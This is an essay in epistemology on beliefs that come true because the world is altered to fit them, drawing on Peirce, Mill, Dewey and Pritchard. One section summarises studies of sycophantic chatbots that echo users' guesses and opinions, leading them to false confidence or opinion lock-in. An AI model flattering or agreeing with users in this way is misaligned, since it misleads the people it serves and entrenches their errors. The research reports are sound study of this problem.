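An experiment can help the seller learn which kind of customers she has only if the two kinds would respond differently. At a price of 0.50, price-sensitive customers buy 95% of the time and the others 65%, so one refusal multiplies the odds that her customers are the less sensitive kind by seven. Harrison and colleagues simulated sellers who switched to an experimental price whenever their credence came within 0.3 of two-thirds. With an experimental price of 0.50, not knowing the kind of customers cost a seller about as much as losing the profit from four of the 2,000 customers. With a nominally experimental price of 1.00, it cost as much as losing the profit from 144.

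Some sellers learn the truth even though they think only about the next customer. In another of the paper's examples, the chance of a sale follows a pair of curves, and the best price for the next sale jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's credence passes 0.54. The uninformative price, 0.95, falls between those two prices, so she never charges it and learns quickly.

Experiments also work less well on people who know about them. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* considers a buyer whose decision today can influence the price tomorrow. Such a buyer has a reason to refuse a price he would otherwise accept, and the seller often does best to post prices that reveal nothing about the buyer.

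An attentive arranger is a worse problem than a crafty buyer. If the islanders have trapped themselves in a mistaken belief, a farmer can break the trap by giving one newcomer a permanent job and a good spade. But if the arranger is still there and finds out, he will take the spade away. Trying something new helps only when the arranger doesn't find out or can't interfere, which is why the islander at the well needed her own jar.

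### Opinions that come back as evidence

People can also become confident in a false belief even when nobody changes the world to match it. Suppose an islander tells the barber that the ferry company is going bankrupt, the barber tells the baker, and the next day the baker tells her. If she treats this as independent evidence, she is counting her own opinion twice.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that something similar may be happening on a large scale with chatbots. Companies train chatbots partly on what people write and prefer. The chatbots then repeat people's opinions back to them, people take this as independent support, and their strengthened opinions go into training the next version.

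In the paper's model, one chatbot and N − 1 people estimate the same unknown number. At each step, they all take a new measurement with some random error. The people report their estimates and how sure they are, and the chatbot combines the reports and announces a result. Each person then combines that result with their own measurements, without accounting for their opinion already being included in it.

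How much harm this does depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight that the chatbot gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the chatbot's, where 1 means taking it at face value. If the chatbot announces one unit of confidence, each person takes up λ₂ of it and hands back λ₁λ₂. Together, the people return (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. The estimates fail to settle on the truth if

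(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Above this threshold, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate. The errors in the first few measurements get repeated until later measurements hardly count. With 100 people and one chatbot, N is 101, and the system crosses the threshold if both weights are above 0.1. If both are 0.2, confidence quadruples each time it goes around the loop, and if both are 0.05, it shrinks to a quarter. In the paper's simulations, all 15 runs settled on a false value when the left side of the inequality was 1.1, and the runs moved toward the true value when it was 0.9.

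Qiu and colleagues point out that a larger group doesn't automatically meet this condition, since people tend to give each voice less weight as the number of voices grows. "False" here also includes even small errors. The theorem shows that the estimates have no chance of settling on exactly the right number, but not how far off they will be. A group that became certain of 20.01 when the answer was 20 would count as locked in.

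In the model of the loop, people's own measurements still point to the truth, and anyone who ignored the chatbot and averaged them would find it. The islander at the well has only her own measurements, and they mislead her, so she could stop listening to everyone else and still be wrong.

Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model to simulate 100 people who held opinions, taken from an internet debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The model also simulated an authority who could see the group's opinions and whom the 100 consulted repeatedly. On all four topics, the opinions started out varied and ended up clustered near one extreme.

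The extremes are less impressive because the simulated people were told that the authority had expertise, and that they must take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex. There is also some doubt whether language models can stand in for people at all. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked six models to imitate 391 people in Britain who had read online comments and then reconsidered their views. None of the models reproduced people's initial views. When they started from views they had generated themselves, none updated them as people did. The lock-in simulation started from text that real people had written, but from the second round on it ran on the model's own output.

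Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted the concepts people mentioned and grouped related ones into a tree. They counted a set of conversations as more diverse if concepts picked from it at random tended to lie on distant branches. They were mainly interested in concepts about morality, politics or religion.

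Diversity on these subjects fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4, as the hypothesis predicts. It rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and cheaper model, and the researchers suggest that users may have been finding new things to do with the models. When they counted concepts of every kind, diversity fell there too. The trend also turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, although one alternative measure rose slightly after one of the switches. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures fell with updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

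Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops happened. The drops also don't measure error, because people who talk about fewer subjects may be no more wrong about them than before.

### Chatbots that agree with a guess

A few recent experiments have tested whether agreeable feedback keeps people from discovering that they are wrong. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to work out the rule. It was that all three numbers are even, but it is natural to guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". People made three guesses and said how confident they were in each. After each guess, a chatbot supplied another sequence that followed the rule.

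The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences:

| Chatbot's sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to conflict with the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth chatbot, with instructions to make people feel clever but none about sequences, led 11.8% of them to the rule.

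People who saw random even numbers did about five times as well as people who used the chatbot without special instructions, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. In the comparison closest to the theory, people did worse with sequences chosen to fit their guesses than with sequences chosen to conflict with them (8.4% against 14.1%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Also, 16% of the random group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose sequences fitted their guesses. If the most puzzled people left, the random group's results would look better than they should.

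Batista and Griffiths also explain why a perfectly rational person could fall for this. Suppose 100 people each have a credence of 0.6 in one rule and 0.4 in another, and 60 of them propose the first to a chatbot and 40 the second. The chatbot shows each person examples generated from the rule that person proposed. If people take these for a fair sample, 60 end up nearly certain of the first rule and 40 nearly certain of the second. The group's average credence in each rule is unchanged, although almost nobody is still in doubt.

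A person who thinks the rule is "goes up by two" expects 8, 10, 12 to follow it, and it does. Much like the islander, she keeps seeing her expectations come true, and she is wrong only about the rule itself.

But the researchers didn't change the world to match a belief. To do that, they would have had to change the rule to "goes up by two" as soon as she guessed it. She would then have been right about the rule and right to be confident, and her remaining mistakes would have been about how it came to be the rule. So the experiment is only indirectly relevant to worlds changed to match beliefs. It tests how confirming examples affect a belief that stays false, such as the belief that the well is safe untreated, using a puzzle that took most people about five minutes and didn't matter to them.

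Other work suggests that agreeable feedback can be hard to guard against. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated an ideally rational user talking to a chatbot that tends to agree. The user could still become confident of something false when the chatbot could not make false claims, or when the user knew it might be flattering them. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students repair faulty machine-learning programs with one chatbot that went along with their misconceptions and another that tended to correct them. They corrected fewer of their misconceptions and did worse at the task with the agreeable chatbot, yet 71% said they noticed no difference between the two.

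The largest of these experiments points the other way. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 people ten tasks each from a set of thirty, including forecasting a company's earnings, working out a tax bill and sharing money with a stranger. People said which way they were leaning on each task, and on about two-thirds of the tasks they then talked to a chatbot before deciding. In the ordinary version of the chatbot, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way they were leaning. Even so, the conversations moved people away from their initial leanings on average, and made their answers somewhat more accurate in tasks that had a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further toward their initial leanings.

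A version of the chatbot instructed to be more supportive moved people back towards their leanings, but left their choices no further apart than when they decided without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the advice contained enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. More than a third of the ordinary chatbot's considerations went against what the person was inclined to do. In Batista and Griffiths's puzzle, the chatbot that fitted its sequences to people's guesses was instructed to give them nothing that went against those guesses, and an arranger who never misses a bucket gives people no contrary evidence either.

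## Whether inquiry stops when opinion is settled

An islander who never comes across contrary evidence could still go and look for some. Whether she does depends on what makes people inquire, and Charles Peirce thought that only doubt does. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), he compares doubt to an irritated nerve. Doubt is uncomfortable, so people struggle to get rid of it. He calls this struggle inquiry, though he admits that the word isn't always apt. Belief is calm, and brings a habit of acting in a certain way when the occasion arises.

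Peirce concludes that the only aim of inquiry is to settle opinion, because a person who reaches a firm belief is satisfied whether or not it is true. In his view, saying that people want a *true* opinion adds nothing, since everyone thinks each of their own opinions true. It also follows that nobody can start an inquiry just by writing down a question. In an 1873 manuscript, Peirce wrote, "When doubt is set at rest inquiry must stop."

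### Four ways to settle an opinion

Peirce describes four methods of getting rid of doubt. The simplest is tenacity, repeating a belief to oneself and avoiding anything that might disturb it. A friend once begged him not to read a certain newspaper, in case its fallacies turned him against free trade. Peirce can't see what to say against a man who manages this all his life, but he thinks it rarely lasts. Sooner or later the man meets people who disagree with him, and it occurs to him that their opinions may be as good as his.

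Under the method of authority, the state teaches the approved doctrines, keeps people ignorant of any others and terrifies dissenters. This can last for centuries, but no state can regulate every opinion, and a few people will notice that they would believe something else if they had grown up elsewhere. Under the a priori method, people talk freely and adopt whatever seems reasonable to them, as Plato did when he matched the distances between the heavenly spheres to the lengths of strings that sound good together. Peirce thinks the resulting beliefs change much as fashions do.

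Peirce prefers the method of science, in which beliefs depend on "something upon which our thinking has no effect". This method assumes that there are real things whose characteristics don't depend on what anyone thinks, and that anyone who investigated them for long enough would reach the same conclusion.

Moving the mail boat's arrival to noon, when the islanders already believe it comes, settles their opinion better than tenacity or authority could. They don't have to avoid visitors, because anyone who goes to the quay will also see the boat come in at noon. Peirce mentions a man so tenacious that he goes on believing fire won't burn him. The man would get burned, but someone who arranged the world to match his belief would make fire harmless to him. Peirce's closing argument against the rivals of science is that people want their opinions to agree with the facts, and that there is no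 reason why those methods should bring this about. The arranger always brings it about, by changing the facts to fit the opinions.

Fitting fails Peirce's demand that beliefs be determined by something our thinking does not affect, since the boat's timetable now depends on what the islanders expected. But Peirce introduced this demand because he thought that opinions would not stay settled without it. He writes that some people do begin to doubt a belief once they see that something other than the facts determined it. If the islanders discovered this about their own beliefs, they would stop trusting the well but would still believe in the noon boat. So if inquiry aims only at settled opinion, it is hard to find a reason in Peirce's argument not to move the boat.

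The demand is also too strict if taken literally. Shipping companies often ask passengers what times they expect or prefer, and people can still find out the timetable. An inquirer needs only that the answer to her question will not change to suit whichever answer she favours.

Peirce also argues that it is immoral as well as unwise to avoid examining a belief for fear that its support is rotten. This objection would apply to an islander who agreed to have the facts changed to fit her beliefs and then forgot agreeing, but not to her neighbours, who don't know there is anything to examine.

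### Mill on opinions that nobody can refute

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues against silencing opinions, but much of his second chapter is about what happens to people when nothing challenges their opinions. This may apply to the islanders, even though the arranger silences nobody and any islander is free to announce that the boat comes at three.

Mill's best-known argument is that a silenced opinion may be true, and that people who suppress it because they are sure it is false assume that they are infallible. The arranger, who knew that the islanders' belief about the boat was false and then made it true, makes no such assumption. But Mill also considers people who would protect an opinion because it is useful, whether or not it is true. He replies that its usefulness is itself a matter of opinion and needs as much discussion as the opinion itself. An arranger who decides that the islanders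 are better off trusting their well has made a judgement about usefulness that nobody has had a chance to dispute.

Mill thinks even our best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded. The islanders may sincerely extend this invitation, and may grow more confident with each year that passes without anyone proving them wrong. They don't realise that the arranger changes the facts to match their beliefs before anyone can.

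Mill's second argument is that a received opinion and its rival often share the truth between them. This applies to the newcomers but hardly to the boat. Before the arranger interfered, the islanders were simply wrong about the newcomers. Now the newcomers really do turn up late, so the islanders have part of the truth. The newcomer who says she would be on time if she had steady work and her own spade has the rest. Fitting has turned a plain mistake into a half-truth, which is probably harder to correct because its supporters can point to months of lateness.

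Mill also suggests a remedy. He writes that people correct their mistakes through discussion as well as experience, because very few facts are clear without explanation. The arranger has spoiled the islanders' experience of the newcomers but has not stopped anyone talking. A farmer who asked a newcomer why she was late could hear about the spade in a minute, though he might take it for an excuse.

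Mill's argument about dead dogma seems to fit best, because it assumes that the received opinion is true. He says that if people never have to defend a true opinion, they forget the grounds for it and eventually even what it means. But he makes an exception for mathematics, where there is nothing to say on the other side, and it seems fair to make another for timetables, because people don't need a vivid understanding of the fact that a boat leaves at noon.

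Mill also concedes a point that a defender of the arranger could quote. He expects people to dispute fewer and fewer questions as they improve, and he thinks this is good for them when the opinions are true. He thinks losing opponents is a real drawback but doesn't outweigh the benefit. He would like teachers to make up for it by presenting the difficulties as forcefully as an opponent would, as Socrates did.

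That remedy works when there are good grounds to recover. A teacher who argues for the geocentric theory can get students to work out why astronomers reject it. If the same teacher asks the islanders how they knew about the noon boat before anyone moved it, they will probably cite the old timetable, which was out of date. They have no good grounds at all for their beliefs about the newcomers' character.

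### Changing things to find out

Peirce and Mill mostly write as if the facts stay fixed while opinion changes to match them. John Dewey offers more support to a defender of fitting the world to belief, because he thought that inquiry normally changes what it studies. His preface to *Logic* (1938) describes inquiry as the "determination of an indeterminate situation". In a passage that Welchman (2002) quotes in *Dewey's Logical Theory*, Dewey treats statements of fact and principle as instruments for the final goal of a "controlled transformation of subject-matter".

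This describes much inquiry fairly well. A mechanic whose engine won't start checks the fuel and then the spark, and stops when the engine runs. Objecting that she made a working engine rather than discovering one would be pedantic. A defender might say that the islanders' opinion likewise conflicted with the boat's timetable, and the arranger resolved the conflict satisfactorily.

Bertrand Russell objected that a definition like Dewey's would count a drill sergeant as an inquirer, because he turns a crowd of recruits into an orderly squad. Dewey's view suggests a more specific reply. In *Essays in Experimental Logic* (1916), Dewey wrote that people assume, in both practical deliberation and scientific research, that every problem arises from a specific situation. The islanders thought they knew when the boat came, so they had no problem about it and did not inquire. The arranger's problem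 was how to save them a wasted afternoon on the quay, and the arranger may have solved it through good inquiry.

Dewey is surely right that people often have to change things to learn about them. Carr, in *Accuracy, Inquiry, and Belief*, tries to say when this helps by distinguishing altering the world to make it more knowable from altering it to make it more predictable. A biologist finds a tiny isolated ecosystem whose future is very hard to predict. The biologist can watch it or burn it to ash, after which nearly all her beliefs about it will be correct. Carr thinks it obvious that good inquiry doesn't require the biologist to burn it.

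One might object that ash is complicated too, so the biologist could still get plenty wrong about it. Carr suggests that she could instead turn the ecosystem into a diamond and bury it in lead-lined concrete. A better objection is that watching the ecosystem would teach her general lessons about biology, so burning it would make her less accurate overall. Carr replies by supposing that she could learn the same lessons from many similar ecosystems. Even then, burning this one doesn't seem to be a better way to inquire into it than watching it.

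Carr says that someone *intervenes into a question* if she does something that changes the objective probability of one of its answers. A person who wants to know where some birds will be in January and locks them in her basement has intervened into her own question. A biologist who adds a new species to an ecosystem to see what would happen has changed the ecosystem, but she hasn't intervened into her question. Her question is what would happen if she added the species, and adding it doesn't change the answer.

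The same distinction separates a curious farmer from the arranger. Both change the facts about a newcomer, but only the farmer stands to learn anything about her. If he gives her a permanent job and a good spade, he changes whether she will be late next month, but he can't decide how she will work under those conditions, which is what he wants to know. The arranger gives her odd days and no spade because he can already predict the result.

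Carr thinks a method's intervening into a question is a reason against using it, but one that other reasons can outweigh. She doesn't claim that intervening is always avoidable. Asking someone whether they want dumplings may give them the idea, and checking whether the person beside you is asleep may wake them.

She is less sure why they are a reason against it. She suggests that deciding what to do may take the place of inquiring, but then burning the ecosystem would be no worse than playing video games, which also takes the place of inquiring. She also suggests that inquiry gains value only from truths that the inquirer can't currently affect, including truths about what *would* happen if the inquirer did one thing or another. Suppose an inquirer can draw a ball from an urn of blue and white balls, or dye them all blue and then draw. She already knows what would happen if she used the dye.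 If she uses it, she predicts the colour correctly but never learns what colour she would have drawn without it.

Carr mentions difficulties for both explanations and doesn't choose between them. The second explanation fits the island fairly well. By moving the boat, the arranger made the islanders right about noon and kept them from learning what they would otherwise have found on the quay.

### Checking what one already believes

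The islanders might still check their beliefs for themselves, unless believing something rules out inquiring into it. Jane Friedman (2019), in *Inquiry and Belief*, defends a claim similar to Peirce's. She imagines that the fictional detective Inspector Morse has murdered a doctor and has to investigate as usual to avoid suspicion. He questions witnesses and takes notes, but he isn't wondering who did it, so he isn't really inquiring. The same goes for an innocent Morse in whom an old enemy has planted false memories of committing the murder. So even a false belief seems to be enough to stop a person inquiring.

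Friedman concludes that one ought not to inquire into a question while believing a complete answer to it. This still allows an islander who believes in the noon boat to drop the belief and look again, or to keep it and collect evidence to convince her stubborn brother. Friedman also argues that a high credence doesn't settle a question the way a belief does. Someone with a lottery ticket can be almost sure that it will lose and still wait to see the result. So the islander whose credence in her well had reached 0.996 might still regard the question as open.

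Her critics think even the mild rule is too strict. In one of their examples, a surgeon knows she has to remove the left kidney but checks the chart one last time anyway. Woodard, in *Why Double-Check?*, argues that a person can rationally double-check something while knowing it, to become more certain, more resilient or more sensitive to error. Haziza (2023), in *Inquiring and Making Sure*, holds that it can be rational to pursue an aim one has already achieved, and that a double-checker is making sure she has knowledge.

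Daniel Friedman (2024), in *Intentions and Inquiry*, tries to save the rule by revising it. He thinks an inquirer intends to answer a question by reaching a particular state of mind, which might be belief, knowledge or certainty. The surgeon already knows, but she can still intend to become certain. Her intention would be irrational only if she thought she had already carried it out, as when a president who has just been sworn in intends to become president.

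He also distinguishes the murderous Morse from a real investigator by what each does when decisive evidence turns up. The investigator will go on collecting it, while Morse will start covering it up. An arranger who goes round the island asking what people expect, and comparing the answers with the timetable, might look like a diligent inquirer. The difference appears when the timetable lists three and people expect another time, because the arranger then changes the schedule to match what they expect.

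On any of these views an islander can check what she believes, though the views differ on whether she has to drop the belief first. If she tests the purified water ten times, she becomes more certain that the well is safe, and probably more resilient too, since one odd reading will no longer trouble her. But she becomes no more sensitive to error, because her test strips would read clean even if she were wrong. Certainty, resilience and sensitivity to error are Woodard's three reasons for double-checking. They usually go together, but at the well an islander can gain the first two without the third.

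She also can't make up for this by checking repeatedly. Jane Friedman's *Checking Again* argues that there can be something wrong with repeated checking even when each check would improve one's evidence, and the checks at the well don't improve hers.

She is also unlikely to feel much need to check. Palmira argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* that people ought to double-check when they get evidence that their thinking may be faulty. Failed predictions are one of the most common sources of such evidence, and the arranger prevents them.

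### When a guess becomes a fact

Some inquiry can continue on the island, because people have no opinion about most things. Where they have none, the arranger has nothing to match. If nobody has any idea how many gulls nest on the north cliff, a curious islander can go and count them.

People often make a guess before they look. Suppose a woman sets out to count gull nests. There are 34, but she guesses 40, and an arranger who changes the world to match people's beliefs also matches their guesses. Before she arrives, the arranger gets six more pairs of gulls to nest there. She counts carefully and finds 40. Her answer is true and her method is accurate, but she would have found 50 if she had guessed 50, so all she has learned about the gulls is what she had already guessed.

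Matching her guesses affects more of her life than matching her beliefs, because she also guesses about questions she hasn't settled. She was still wondering about the nests on her way up the path. It also penalises her for being precise. If she had guessed "between 30 and 50", the arranger could have left the cliff unchanged, and she would have counted 34.

Peirce says that Kepler tried 22 hypotheses about the orbit of Mars before he hit on the right one. If an arranger had moved Mars to match Kepler's first hypothesis, that hypothesis would have been correct, and he would not have needed to try the others. Everybody would now know the orbit of Mars, but they would not know how a planet moves when nobody has guessed its orbit. If Kepler had then guessed a different kind of curve for Jupiter, the arranger would have made that guess correct too.

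Jane Friedman notes that Sextus Empiricus and Descartes both wanted inquirers to begin without an opinion. On the island this is a practical way round the problem, because an islander who counts before she guesses will find 34 nests. She could also exploit the arranger's limits by asking about last year's nests, or by having her brother make a different guess.

An inquirer needs a motive, such as doubt or curiosity, and a means, which is evidence that would come out differently if the answer were different. She also needs a point in looking, which there usually is only if the answer doesn't depend on what she already thinks. The gull-counter and her neighbours each lack a different one of these. An islander who feels sure of the noon boat has lost the motive. If the company changed the timetable again, a walk to the quay would show it, but she sees no reason to check. An islander who knows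 about the buckets has plenty of motive and a real fact about the well to discover, but her strips are no use as a means. The gull-counter is curious and can count, but there is no point in her looking because her own guess settled the number.

These losses call for different remedies. A disagreement with her brother might give the first islander a motive to inquire, and a sample from her own jar would give the second a means to do so. Neither would help the woman on the cliff. That might not matter if she only wanted there to be 40 nests, but she wanted to know how many there were.

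Her guesses still don't determine whether somebody is arranging things. Suppose she draws a number between 1 and 100 from a hat, forms no opinion of her own, tells her trusting brother that this is how many nests there are on the south cliff, and then counts them. Without an arranger, the chance of a match is at most 1 in 100, and the chance of three matches on three different cliffs is at most one in a million. Even if she initially gave only a 1 in 10,000 chance to there being an arranger who would match whatever her brother believed, three matches should make her about 99% sure of it. Her brother would have been right about the nests every time. She would have changed things to find something out, and nobody would have made her discovery true by believing it.

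## Whether a belief made true from outside is knowledge

The trusting brother was right about the number of nests on three cliffs in a row, although his sister had drawn every number from a hat. He could hardly have been wrong, because an arranger made the nests match whatever he believed. His sister knew how many nests there were because she went and counted them, but it would be odd to say that he knew too. If he didn't, a theory of knowledge may supply a norm about how belief and world come to match, which the modest accounts of direction of fit left out.

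Philosophers have long agreed that a true belief isn't always knowledge, since it can be a lucky guess. Until the 1960s, most thought that a true belief was knowledge if the person had good reasons for it. Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in 1963, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* retells both. In one, Smith is waiting for a job interview. She watches another applicant, Nelson, count the ten coins in her pocket, and overhears the boss say that Nelson will get the job. Smith concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in her pocket. But the boss misspoke. Smith herself will get the job, and she happens to have ten coins in her pocket too. Her belief is true and she has good reasons for it, but nearly everyone agrees that it isn't knowledge.

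### Beliefs that could not easily be false

Smith was lucky, and philosophers have proposed two main accounts of the luck that rules out knowledge. One requires a belief to be sensitive, meaning that the person would not have held it had it been false. The other requires it to be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false, given how she formed it. Smith's belief is neither sensitive nor safe, because she could easily have left home with nine coins, and she would then have believed the same thing and been wrong.

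The two conditions give different results for a man who drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his block of flats and a few minutes later believes it is in the basement. If the bag had got stuck on the third floor, he would still think it was in the basement, so his belief isn't sensitive. But the chute is in good order and the bag could not easily have got stuck, so his belief is safe. Most people would say he knows where his rubbish is, and Pritchard prefers safety partly for this reason.

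A belief can be very likely to be true and still be unsafe. Someone who believes her lottery ticket lost, based only on the odds, is almost certain to be right, but Pritchard counts her belief as unsafe because it would have been false if a few balls had fallen differently. He also looks at other beliefs the person might have formed in the same way. If someone's broken calculator happens to show 156 for 12 times 13, the answer she believes could not have been false. Her belief is still unsafe because the calculator might easily have shown a wrong answer, and she would have believed that too.

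### The broken thermometer

Pritchard used to defend the view that knowledge is just safe true belief. He gave it up partly because of the case of Temp, who finds out how warm his room is by reading a thermometer. Temp has no reason to distrust the thermometer, but it is broken, and its reading wanders at random within a range. A helper hidden in the room controls the thermostat. Whenever Temp checks the thermometer, the helper makes sure the room's temperature matches the reading.

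Suppose the thermometer shows 19 degrees. The helper brings the room to 19, and Temp correctly believes that it is 19. The thermometer could easily have shown 22, but then the helper would have brought the room to 22, and Temp would still have been right. He would not form a false belief from the thermometer in any nearby possibility, so his belief is safe. It may even be safer than the belief of someone with a working thermometer, which could develop a fault when there is no helper to adjust the room to match it.

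Pritchard adds in a note that Temp's beliefs are also sensitive, since the helper would have made the room match them whatever happened. This is less clear. If the room had not been at 19 because the thermometer showed 22, Temp would not have believed it was 19. But if the thermometer had shown 19 and the helper's hand had slipped, Temp would have believed it was 19 anyway. With a working thermometer, changing the room's temperature is enough to change the reading. So if we test sensitivity by changing only the room's temperature and what follows from it, Temp fails and the owner of a working thermometer passes. This doesn't make sensitivity a good condition on knowledge, because the man with the rubbish fails the same test.

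Pritchard thinks Temp does not know the temperature. Temp's beliefs have the "wrong direction of fit with the facts", and they are true because of the helper rather than any ability of his own. Pritchard doubts that any condition about nearby possibilities could rule out such beliefs. Such a condition requires belief and fact to match across a range of cases, and they match just as well when the fact is changed to fit the belief.

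He therefore adds a second condition. On his theory, knowledge is safe true belief that comes from the person's cognitive abilities, and she must deserve a significant degree of credit for being safely right. He doesn't require that she deserve most of the credit, because a traveller who gets off a train in a strange city and asks the first person she meets for directions comes to know the way, though most of the credit belongs to the person she asked. In *Anti-risk Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard (2020) recasts the safety condition in terms of risk instead of luck, but he still holds that a helpful demon could make a person's beliefs safe without making them knowledge.

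### How much credit Temp deserves

The obvious objection to this theory is that Temp's abilities do have something to do with his being right. Kelp (2013), in *Knowledge*, tells a similar story about a man called Elmo. Elmo consulted a thermometer rather than a lamp-post or a dog. He would have ignored a thermometer labelled "out of order", and he would not have believed a reading of minus twenty. Pritchard says much the same about the traveller to show that she deserves some credit. She asked a person rather than a lamp-post, would have avoided an obvious tourist, and would have been suspicious if the stranger had told her to get back on the train.

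Kelp argues that if this is enough credit for the traveller to know the way, it is also enough for Elmo to know the temperature, so Pritchard can get only one of the two cases right. In a 2014 reply in *Synthese*, Hudson agrees that Pritchard's theory ought to count Temp as knowing, and finds weaknesses in three of Pritchard's arguments that Temp doesn't know. Hudson thinks Pritchard could still deny that Temp knows by adding a requirement, but concedes that this requirement is controversial.

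The one difference between Elmo's situation and Temp's is that Kelp's helper would adjust the *reading* to match the room, so Elmo's beliefs follow the facts, with a person doing what the mercury normally does. Some people may think that Elmo knows the temperature, though Kelp disagrees. Kelp's argument about credit applies to Temp despite this difference, since we can suppose that Temp is just as careful about which thermometers he trusts.

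*On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* quotes the philosopher Keith Lehrer's story of Truetemp, who has a device surgically implanted in his head that senses the temperature and makes him think of it. Truetemp's beliefs follow the temperature, as beliefs should, which makes him Temp's opposite. But Carter, in *A Problem for Pritchard’s Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, denies that Truetemp gets these beliefs by exercising an ability, because there is nothing he can set out to do to learn the temperature. Carter says that being struck with lightning by a demon every 25 December wouldn't be an ability of Truetemp's either.

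Pritchard has two separate complaints about Temp, and either can apply without the other. Truetemp's beliefs have the right direction of fit but owe nothing to his ability. If Temp is careful, his beliefs owe something to his ability, but their direction of fit is still wrong. This is awkward for Pritchard, who added the ability condition to secure the right direction. *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology* (Broncano-Berrocal 2014) argues that the condition fails to do this, and that Pritchard's two conditions together are therefore not enough for knowledge. *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* also argues that, even with the condition, his theory fails in the sort of case that led him to add it.

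Carter questions whether knowledge needs two conditions at all. Pritchard's argument requires that a person can meet either condition without the other. Temp is his example of safety without ability. For ability without safety, he relies on cases like one in which a woman looks out of her kitchen window and recognises her colleague Tony. Kelp (2011), in *In Defence of Virtue Epistemology*, adds that Tony's identical twin, whom she has never heard of, is visiting and is just around the corner. She could easily have seen the twin and taken him for Tony. Pritchard would say that recognising Tony is still her achievement, though not knowledge. Carter denies that an achievement is compatible with this kind of luck. If Carter is right, a stricter ability condition might exclude lucky beliefs as well as Temp's.

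### Being right because of one's ability

In *Stratified Virtue Epistemology*, Carter compares two stricter conditions. John Greco's condition is that a person knows something only when her ability is the most salient part of the causal explanation of why she is right. Temp's ability to read a thermometer is much less salient than the person hiding in the room with a thermostat, so Temp doesn't know. But the stranger at the station is also more salient than the traveller's ability, so Pritchard objects that, under this condition, the traveller wouldn't know the way either.

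Greco's account also faces a difficulty if helpers become common, because it makes what is salient depend partly on what is normal. If every household had always had a hidden helper, nobody would think the helper worth mentioning, and Temp's ability might become the most salient part of the explanation of why his belief is true. He would then count as knowing the temperature only because his neighbours had helpers too.

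Ernest Sosa's condition is that a person's being right must manifest her competence. As Kelp explains it, a competence such as archery has three parts: basic skill, being in a fit state to use it, and suitable surroundings. If the wind blows a good shot off course and a helper with a wind machine blows it back onto the target, the hit doesn't manifest the archer's competence, because the winds weren't normal. Similarly, Temp can read a thermometer and is wide awake, but the thermometer isn't working. The traveller's surroundings are suitable, since the stranger knows the way and isn't lying to her. So the condition handles both cases, and Kelp combines it with safety to deal with the identical twin.

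*Dispositional Robust Virtue Epistemology versus Anti-luck Virtue Epistemology* objects that a condition like Sosa's cannot by itself account for the ways knowledge depends on things outside the knower. Such a condition also leaves part of the explanation to the description of suitable surroundings. If those surroundings must include a working thermometer, the right direction of fit is already required, because a working thermometer is one whose reading follows the temperature.

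A working boat timetable is harder to classify. A company that publishes a noon sailing is supposed to make the boat leave at noon, and a passenger who reads the timetable knows when to be at the quay. The boat follows the timetable, and nobody thinks this stops her knowing. So Temp's problem can't just be that the room follows the thermometer. The passenger is right because the company keeps to its timetable, as she relies on it to do, whereas Temp relies on his thermometer to respond to the room, which it doesn't do.

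### When the believer knows about the helper

A thermostat is like the timetable. A woman sets the dial to 19 degrees, and an hour later she believes that the room is at 19 degrees. Although the room has followed the dial, she knows its temperature because she relies on the thermostat to bring the room to that setting. Miracchi and Carter describe Timothy Williamson's idea that action is the mirror image of knowledge, with the direction of fit reversed. The woman has done both, since she changed the room to match her intention and her belief now matches the room.

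Suppose she buys a more advanced thermostat that, without her knowing, detects what temperature she expects and keeps the room at that. She thinks the room is at 19 degrees because it usually is in April. She is right, and could not easily have been wrong, but she doesn't know that it is 19, because the thermostat keeps it there to match her belief, not because it is April. She can still feel how warm the room is, and if people can judge warmth to within about three degrees, she knows it is between 16 and 22. Temp can tell this by feel too, and needs the helper only for the exact figure.

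Suppose Temp first learns only that the thermometer is broken. He should then stop trusting it, and so give up a method that was bound to give him true beliefs. According to *Anti-luck virtue epistemology and epistemic defeat*, some information counts against a claim to know by showing that the person's ability doesn't properly explain why she is safely right. Once Temp also learns about the helper, he can believe the readings again, for a new reason. He then knows that the room is at 19 in much the same way as the passenger knows when the boat will leave.

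Pritchard gives an example that supports this. A man wrongly believes he is clairvoyant, and his powerful wife fixes horse races so that his predictions come true. A friend who knows about the fixing can rely on the man's tips. The man doesn't know which horse will win tomorrow, but the friend seems to know once he has heard the man's prediction. An informed Temp is in the friend's position, except that he relies on a thermometer instead of the man's predictions.

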